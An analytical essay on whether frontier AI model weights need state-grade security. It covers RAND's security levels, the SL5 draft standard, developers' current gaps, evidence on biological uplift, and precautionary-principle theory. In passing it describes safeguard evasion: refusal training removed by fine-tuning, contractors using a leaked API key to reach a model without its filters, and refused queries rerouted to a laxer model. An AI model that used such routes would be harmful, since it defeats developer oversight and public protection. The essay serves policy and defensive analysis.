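# Precautionary arguments for state-grade security of AI model weights, and the objection that precaution creates risks of its own

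## What is state-grade security for model weights, and how far are developers from it?

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions or trillions of these numbers and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model without going through its developer.

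Some researchers, security officials and AI developers argue that the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) need protection that would defeat even the best state hackers. One of their reasons is that a stolen model might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has proved that it would, but they argue that the danger is too great to wait for proof. This kind of reasoning is known as the precautionary principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the principle, argues that precaution against one risk creates others. Applied to model weights, his objection is that heavy security may slow safety research, deepen secrecy and intensify races between companies and between states. Much of the dispute depends on what such security would consist of and how little of it exists.

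### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, set the terms of the discussion. It starts from the difference between making a model and running one. To make GPT-4, OpenAI needed thousands of years of computing time on specialised chips, at a reported cost of $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Anyone who wants to rebuild such a model needs the chips, the data and the accumulated engineering tricks. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and in 2024 it estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A model that takes up terabytes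 is too large for a laptop and needs a set of specialised chips, which a state already has and a small group would have to rent.

Most of a developer's safeguards against misuse are separate from the model's weights. Customers use the model on the developer's own servers, so the developer can screen requests and answers with classifiers (smaller programs), keep records, look for suspicious patterns over weeks and close accounts. For example, Anthropic released two models in 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with broader blocking classifiers and Mythos 5 goes only to invited users.

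A stolen copy comes without these safeguards. The only protection it keeps is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and a thief can remove that with further training, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential software uses to access a model over the internet, and used it to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the models, Mythos Preview, was accessible for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the weights, but if someone had, Anthropic could not have cut off their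 access by revoking a key.

Leaks of model weights are effectively permanent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Publishing weights deliberately has the same result. RAND therefore excludes open-weight models from its analysis, since guarding one copy of a public file is pointless, and the proposal for state-grade security applies only to closed models.

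One reason to guard the weights in particular is that they are easier to protect than a model's other secrets. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. Weights run to terabytes, and few jobs at an AI company require anyone to read the whole file, so the company can let staff use a model through interfaces that resist copying. The other secrets remain a problem, and Thiergart called algorithmic secrets even harder to protect, since the valuable part may be a couple of lines of code.

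### RAND's five levels

RAND grades defences by the attacker they can stop. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and capabilities, listed the known routes to a model's weights, and asked experts how feasible each route would be for each class. The resulting scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
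| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of these institutions |

State-grade security means SL4 and SL5, the two levels that address state hackers. They differ in how badly the hackers want the weights. An AI company needs SL4 against an intelligence service that has the company on a long list of targets, and SL5 once that service's government has put the company at the top of the list.

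RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Its list of attack routes is fairly well supported, because for most of them RAND found a real case in which someone had used the method or a close analogue. The feasibility scores are less reliable, because they are rounded averages of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND also warns that its classes mark points on a continuum. "SL3" is therefore a useful shared term for a rough standard of defence, but a company's place on the scale depends a good deal on who assesses it.

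### What SL5 would require

A more detailed plan for the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

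SL5 is meant to counter an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The stated aim is only a security posture that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. The target date is 2028 or 2029. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

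The primary use case for SL5, in the words of the draft, is "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D", meaning a company whose models do most of the work of building their successors. Thiergart and colleagues reason that such a company would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and that rival states would have strong incentives to steal the models or sabotage the work. Their threat model does not include biological weapons, so an advocate who wants SL5 for fear of a stolen model's biological knowledge has to show separately that a design made for another purpose fits.

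Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI systems might build their own successors within one or two years. If those forecasts hold, the protection would arrive at about the same time as the systems it is meant to protect, or later.

The SL5 network is designed to be air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It may cover several sites joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data.

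The network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the protected weights and every machine that needs direct access to them for training, adjusting or running a model or studying its internal workings. Each enclave stays within a single facility and contains as little software as possible. Programs run there only after they have passed tests and been cryptographically signed. AI models run autonomous experiments elsewhere in the network, in confined environments.

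Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, which should hold even if an attacker has defeated every other defense. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes stealing them slow. As an illustration, two terabytes would take about 23 days to send at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the file, but would still have to stay undetected throughout the transfer. The limit also applies to the developer, whose staff must carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Training a model across several sites requires constant, heavy data exchange between them, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may be infeasible under the limit. They suggest exchanging data once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative.

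The buildings follow a suitable part of ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. They therefore have double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, shielding against the electromagnetic signals that equipment emits, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights.

Staff are assigned to five sensitivity levels based on what they can access. At the upper levels, the company interviews employees and their references, closely monitors work on the most restricted systems, and imposes obligations that continue after employment ends. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected zones unescorted, and they must follow a two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is close enough or whether the state would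 have to do the vetting.

Developers cannot meet some of the requirements on their own. Chips should protect a model even when an attacker controls the host computer or has physical possession of the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. Chips take years to design, so a laboratory has to press its suppliers for these protections long before it needs them. An attacker can also corrupt a model by planting text in its training material. The draft calls for screening all incoming data, but says that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem.

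The SL5 design best protects models that a company keeps to itself, which bears directly on the biological argument. RAND assumed that a commercial model has to be available online to its customers, which limits how far a company can isolate it. The SL5 network serves development, training and internal use, and in her 2025 talk Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. A model that the public can use has to run outside the air gap, and its weights have to be there with it. For a model on general sale, the realistic standard would therefore have to be SL4 or some new arrangement that keeps a link to customers while still resisting a state.

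### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose summary appeared in Daily Sabah, could not independently verify the report. Some retellings overstated the claim, including Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, which put both companies below SL3. According to Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek account of the story, the assessments judge how well the companies would resist an attack and do not report that anyone has stolen a model. Newmoney also reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, thinks their protection falls well short of what is needed to resist advanced state attacks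 and that the industry has been slow to act on years of warnings.

In the replies to the newspaper that Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarises, neither company said the rating was wrong. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and called protecting the strongest models a matter of national security that required public and private cooperation. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

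Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had gone further in August, and its evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. According to rud.is, an appendix on weight security explains that the company's current protections, called ASL-3 (Anthropic's own standard, distinct from RAND's SL3), are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. Its statement about itself deserves more weight, because a company gains little by advertising such a gap and it is less clear how much Anthropic can know about its competitors' defences.

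The appendix lists ten controls, and several are weaker versions of what SL5 would require. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth, requires two people to approve access to weights, allows only approved programs to run, and divides its network into segments. The list does not include an air gap or intelligence-grade buildings. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and does not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell how strong any one control is.

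Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. Model capabilities, which attackers can also use, improve faster than defences. And as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make it harder to copy a model's behaviour through its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with other ways of getting an unrestricted model.

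In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and on their way to a solid SL3, with some much lower and a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If her guess and the newspaper's sources are both right, OpenAI and Anthropic advanced by at most one level in a year and a half. Both are weak evidence, and Thiergart leads the effort to build SL5, so the comparison is only a rough indication of the companies' pace. Laboratories were at least hiring from the US intelligence agencies, OpenAI reportedly from the CIA, according to a November report by Constantin (2026), *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

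Even less is public about attempted thefts. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report, that OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of distillation, in which Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, but that few cases of stolen weights are known. Distillation produces only an imitation of a model, whereas a thief who steals the weights has the model itself. The lack of public information about thefts prompted Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley and his party's senior member on the House select committee on China, to write to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for an account of their defences.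 His letters warned that China could use a stolen model to wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a hostile non-state group could use one to put all of humanity at risk.

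## How good is the evidence that stolen weights would help someone make a biological weapon?

The public evidence is fairly good for the first steps between a theft of weights and a biological attack, and poor for the later ones. A deliberate epidemic could kill a very large number of people, but specialists disagree about how much closer current models bring anyone to causing one. The biological case for state-grade security is therefore precautionary. If researchers had shown that a stolen model would let a small group start an epidemic, a government could simply compare the expected deaths with the price of the security. If there were no evidence at all, stolen models would deserve no more attention than any other imaginable disaster.

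Developers are unsure too. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses of its Claude models, that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say the same of its current models, and it tightened their safeguards without waiting for proof that they could provide such help.

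### The chain from theft to attack

A stolen model leads to a biological attack only if five things happen in turn. Someone steals the weights. The thief removes whatever safeguards remain in the model. The model then gives its new user real uplift, meaning that the user can do more with it than with the internet, textbooks, colleagues and the other models within reach. The user turns that help into a working agent, a pathogen or toxin that can do harm. Finally, someone uses it. The chance of an attack by this route is a product:

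P(attack) = P(theft) × P(safeguards removed) × P(uplift) × P(working agent) × P(use)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If each of the five steps had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. For an attack that killed a million people, the expected loss would then be about 30,000 lives, enough to justify a great deal of security. If one of the steps instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would fall to about 60 lives. Nobody has reliable numbers for the real steps, and the expected loss depends heavily on whether any one of them is close to impossible.

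The first two steps have the best support. The evidence for them is the earlier leaks, Anthropic's admission about state attackers, and how easily a model can be trained to stop refusing requests.

There is almost no public evidence involving AI for the last two steps. We know from history that a state can make biological weapons if it wants to. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. It is not known whether a model would enable a smaller or less competent group to do the same, and tests of a model cannot show whether anyone would go on to build a weapon. Most of the research is on the middle step, uplift.

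### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on uplift, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers, much as a stolen copy would.

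The participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instruction in laboratory work. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

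The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), so the models gave no visible help on this measure. But with so few successes, the result rules out very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to about 2.6 times as likely.

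The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and the biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
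| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Other results slightly favour AI. On one of the easier tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The people with AI also got further through the procedures, and led at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent. An analysis that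 researchers design after seeing their data deserves less trust than one they registered, but here there was almost nothing to measure on the registered outcome.

The study does count against dramatic claims, because it makes it unlikely that chatbots of mid-2025 multiplied a typical novice's chances at such a task by more than about 2.6. It also suggests why strong test scores did not carry over to the lab. Novices may not know what to ask or may not notice wrong answers, and the models were often wrong on the tasks that required design. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

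Yet the trial is weak evidence about the thieves whom advocates of state-grade security fear. Its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which an attacker would need to do. They were also novices, and a trained biologist may get much more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so the only randomised evidence on physical work concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

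### Why tests on a computer look worse

Novices gain far more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models, and found that access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The main figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to roughly three and a half times its original level. Only one test, which asked for long answers in virology, showed no gain.

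Models also do well without a human partner. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on work that needs both biology and programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. Its developers also had OpenAI's o4-mini write a protocol for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully. A robot could partly make up for the lack of skill in delicate manual work that stopped so many people in the Cambridge trial. But someone would still have to own and supply the robot, and assembling DNA is far from producing a finished weapon.

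According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work, and how much it helps may also depend on what the user already knows. This fits the results so far. The people who would gain most from a stolen model may therefore be those who already have laboratories and trained staff, which a state is more likely to have than a terrorist cell.

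### What Anthropic has concluded since

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the job of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026), published with its newest models on 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1, its strongest model at the time, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

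In the system card for the previous generation, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 decision much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Less capable models now fall under the lower threshold, CB-1. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic released the smaller Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". That wording may reflect caution, since a company can give a model the stricter protections without having established that the model needs them.

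The CB-1 finding is compatible with the Cambridge trial, because Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than the models in the trial and Anthropic's definition does not put a number on "meaningfully". A model that multiplied a novice's chances by 1.4 might or might not meet that definition, depending on who decides. Hong and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed measure of how much uplift matters.

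Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so how far to trust its conclusions depends partly on its incentives. It has little reason to invent a CB-1 finding, which leads it to block a wide range of biological questions, many of them from legitimate scientists. A decision that a model has *not* reached CB-2 is more convenient for the company, so outside checks matter more there. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, emphasizes how much the decision depends on labour-intensive evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, before Anthropic released the Mythos 5 generation.

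### What state-linked scientists asked Claude to do

Unlike benchmarks, Anthropic's report on misuse concerns real users. It describes five cases of biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. In the first, an online platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. One request concerned a grant application for a project at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. The company banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator also rebuilt the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model.

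In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher had to use two of the company's weakest models, and the investigators judged the help mostly clerical. The classifiers did not stop the work in the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two were state-backed projects on venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses.

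Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists, and does not claim that they intended harm or that the cases are a sign of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions. If the account is right, it suggests that some state-linked laboratories want American frontier models enough to evade the blocks, and that at least one of them probably has the virus samples that such research needs. It is not evidence about use, the last step of the chain.

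The cases also show how theft of a model's weights would weaken the developer's ability to monitor how the model is used. Anthropic's staff found these researchers only because their requests passed through systems the company could monitor. That monitoring was already incomplete, since the platform in the first case hid some of its traffic behind a service that keeps no record of what users write.

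### What the step beyond SL3 adds

The argument for state-grade security depends on what SL4 or SL5 would prevent that a solid SL3 would not. A convincing case that stolen weights are dangerous would not be enough, because companies could stop many thieves with weaker security.

State-grade security adds little protection against terrorists beyond what SL3 is supposed to provide. A terrorist group that wanted the weights would have to break into the company, recruit an insider or buy the file from criminals. SL3 is supposed to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and few terrorist groups are likely to hack better than a syndicate. If the concern is a small group using a stolen model, the first priority is to finish SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly not clearly done by December 2026.

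The extra protection is therefore mainly against states, which already have experts. A government with a programme like Biopreparat can make known weapons without a chatbot, so a stolen CB-1 model would add little to its abilities. A stolen CB-2 model could add more, because experts who can develop new weapons are scarce even in a large state programme. Anthropic's remark about well-resourced attackers is the most direct support for state-grade security on biological grounds, but it is a company's judgement about its own model, and no published trial supports it.

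A state with good hackers and few good biologists would gain most from stealing the weights, because it could acquire an ability that would otherwise take it many years to develop. Intelligence agencies are better placed than AI researchers to judge how many governments fit that description and how many of those want biological weapons.

A state that stole a model might also hand it to an allied armed group, publish it to hurt a rival, or guard it so badly that someone steals it again. The people SL3 was supposed to stop would then have the model. This argument is stronger than the one about a state's own use, because it does not assume that the state wants an epidemic. But a government would have good reason to keep a stolen frontier model to itself, since every extra copy would reduce its strategic value. Whoever received a copy would also need specialised chips to run it. No state is publicly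 known to have stolen a model's weights and passed them on, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about motives and carelessness.

### How long a stolen lead would last

Any help a thief gets from stolen weights may soon be freely available to others. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. If open-weight models' knowledge of biology keeps pace with their general ability, a model as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would be free to download a few months later. Securing the weights of Mythos 5 against a state would not prevent that.

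The four-month figure may be too short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. None of these estimates directly measures the lag in biology, which is the one that matters for this argument.

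Preventing theft can be worthwhile even if public models would soon catch up. If a model crosses CB-2, a few months could give health agencies and the companies that sell synthetic DNA time to prepare. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so a thief who stole an unreleased model would be further ahead of the public. Preventing theft only delays access, though, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the time and whether open-weight developers keep publishing models that could do the same harm.

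Distillation needs only a model's answers, so protecting the weights with an air gap or a bandwidth limit doesn't stop it. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. MeriTalk reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

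How much dangerous ability distillation transfers is uncertain. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over to every subject, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic loses business to distillation, which is a reason to want independent results. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals. A state that can distil has less reason to steal weights if making a weapon takes only general competence, but theft keeps its advantage if it takes abilities that only the original has.

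Distillation may also be shortening the open-weight lag. Two of the six companies that the agencies named, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish some of the strongest open-weight models. If they caught up partly by training on American models' answers, developers who stopped this would lengthen the lag. That would make their own weights more valuable to a thief, so state-grade security would have more to protect.

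## What do the strong and weak precautionary principles say, and what would each demand here?

Developers have to decide how well to guard model weights before anyone knows how much a stolen model would help an attacker. Regulators of chemicals and pollution have faced similar decisions for decades, and have often made them badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Officials disregarded the possible damage to people's lungs because nobody had proved it, and by the time researchers did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

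The precautionary principle is a response to such cases. A German precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, became the basis of West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) cites a count of at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of the idea. His *Precautions & nature* (2008) counts twenty or more definitions and notes that they are not compatible with one another. They range from a rule that uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing harm to a ban on any risky activity until someone proves it safe.

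### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a state may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply the principle "according to their capabilities", and it covers only the environment. Anyone who applies it to an AI company's servers is therefore extending its reasoning beyond its scope.

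The best-known strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came from a meeting of mostly scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm does not have to be serious, the precautions do not have to be cost-effective, and whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof. The statement addresses corporations as well as governments, so it would apply directly to an AI company. It also calls for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including "no action", which here would mean not training the model.

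When Sunstein quotes the Wingspread text in his 2003 article, he leaves out the word "fully", which makes the principle sound as if it applied to threats with no established cause at all. Critics and defenders often discuss a principle stronger than the Wingspread wording, one that requires protection whenever serious harm cannot be ruled out and requires those who create the risk to prove safety. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close to this stronger principle. According to the passage Sunstein quotes, activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

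### The three parts of every version

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. A *damage condition* describes the kind of harm that counts. A *knowledge condition* sets how much evidence must link the activity to the harm. If both conditions hold, the principle prescribes a *remedy*, which can be anything from more research to a ban. Different choices for these parts produce different versions of the principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises Manson's analysis and builds on it.

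| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent has the burden of proof |
| Strong principle | Serious harm | Nobody can rule the harm out | Protect until the proponent proves safety |

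For model weights, the harm is a biological attack that a stolen model made possible. The evidence is whatever supports the chain from theft to attack. The remedy in dispute is state-grade security, but it is only one of several. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution, and each has a counterpart here:

- *Abstinence* means giving up the activity, so a developer would not train the model, or would leave biology out of its training.
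- *Prevention* makes the harm less likely, for example through better security or through checks on who orders synthetic DNA.
- *Mitigation* limits the damage while the activity goes on, for example through early detection of outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment.
- *Amelioration* repairs damage afterwards, for example through vaccines and compensation.

A principle that requires precautions does not determine which of these to take. An argument for state-grade security has to show that guarding the weights does more good than spending the same money on detecting outbreaks, which would also help against natural diseases and attackers who never used AI.

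Turner and Hartzell also point out that the Wingspread principle is in the passive voice ("precautionary measures should be taken"), so it does not specify who must act or who must pay. They consider assigning the duty to whoever does the activity or contributes to it, but find that "contributes" is vague too. SL5 raises the same difficulty because a laboratory cannot build all of it alone. Under a duty on contributors, a chip supplier that declined to redesign its products or a government that declined to vet the laboratory's staff might be in breach.

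### Four versions as rules for weights

Legal scholar Richard Stewart's *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002) sorts versions of the precautionary principle into four types, from weakest to strongest. They were written for pollutants and industrial activities, but they can be turned into rules for model weights.

| Stewart's version | General rule | Rule for weights |
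|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a harm does not by itself rule out regulation | A government may require SL4 or SL5 before anyone proves that a stolen model would help an attacker |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity some distance below the level at which harm is expected | Estimate how much protection a model needs and provide one level more |
| Best available technology | Use the best available controls unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Guard every frontier model with the strongest protection that exists, unless the developer shows that a stolen copy would be harmless |
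| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Train nothing until state-grade protection exists, and then only if it leaves no appreciable risk |

The non-preclusion version is close to Rio, and it permits state-grade security without requiring it.

The margin-of-safety version does set a requirement, which is one level above the estimated need. If the main worry is a terrorist group, the estimate is SL3 and the rule requires SL4. If it is an ordinary state operation, the estimate is SL4 and the rule requires SL5. If it is an operation at the top of a state's priorities, the estimate is already SL5, and there is no higher level. The rule also works less well for security than for chemicals. A regulator can set a chemical's limit at a tenth of the dose that harmed laboratory animals, but RAND's levels describe types of attacker, and nobody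 knows how much risk one extra level removes.

The requirements of the best-available-technology version depend on what "available" means. Intelligence agencies already use air gaps, shielded buildings and two-person rules, but no commercial chip yet protects a model from someone who physically possesses the chip. The rule would therefore require much of SL5 but not all of it. Unless "available" means available for the intended use, the rule would also require air gaps for models that companies sell to the public, even though those models cannot work behind one.

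The demand to train nothing until state-grade protection exists is milder than the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle on which it rests. Stewart's prohibition lasts until the proponent shows that no appreciable risk remains. An SL5 facility would help show this, but a developer would still have to deal with insiders, distillation and the chance that the defences fail.

Stewart rejects the strong versions, which ban activities or impose technology on them because of uncertain risks. He thinks they would make society worse off, and that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution. But he wants regulators to consider people's aversion to very large harms and the value of gathering information before allowing a risky activity. On that view, the case for guarding weights has to rest on the size of the possible harm and on what developers might learn by waiting.

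### The strong argument

Written out as premises, the strong argument for state-grade security runs as follows:

1. A capable state could steal the weights of a frontier model that has less than state-grade security.
2. Nobody can rule out that stolen weights would help someone cause a biological catastrophe.
3. Where nobody can rule out serious harm from an activity, those who carry it out must protect against the harm until they prove that the activity is safe.
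4. Developers have not proved that a stolen model would be safe.
5. Only state-grade security protects against the harm.
6. Therefore developers must give frontier models state-grade security.

The claim that a state could steal the weights has good support, including Anthropic's own admission about the industry's defences.

Nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The Cambridge laboratory trial was too small to exclude a substantial benefit from AI, and Anthropic's finding that its strongest model fell short of CB-2 was uncertain. The premise requires only that a catastrophe be possible, so even weak evidence satisfies it.

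For the same reason, it is hard to imagine any developer proving safety. Suppose a company gave a model to *n* testers working independently, and none of them could complete a dangerous task. By a standard statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If all 77 people in the AI group of the Cambridge trial had failed, a success rate of 4 per cent would still have been possible. To show this way that the rate was below one in a million, a company would need about three million failures in a row. It could instead argue from theory, for example that a very small model knows too little biology to help anyone, but such arguments do not work for frontier models.

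The weakest factual premise is that only state-grade security protects against the harm. Distillation and open-weight models can spread some of the same abilities without theft, and even the designers of SL5 do not claim that it would certainly stop a determined state. If the strong principle requires proof of safety, SL5 does not satisfy it, and the argument goes beyond requiring state-grade security to support a ban on training such models. A supporter can reply that the principle requires the most protection possible, not certainty. But then developers no longer have to prove safety, and someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

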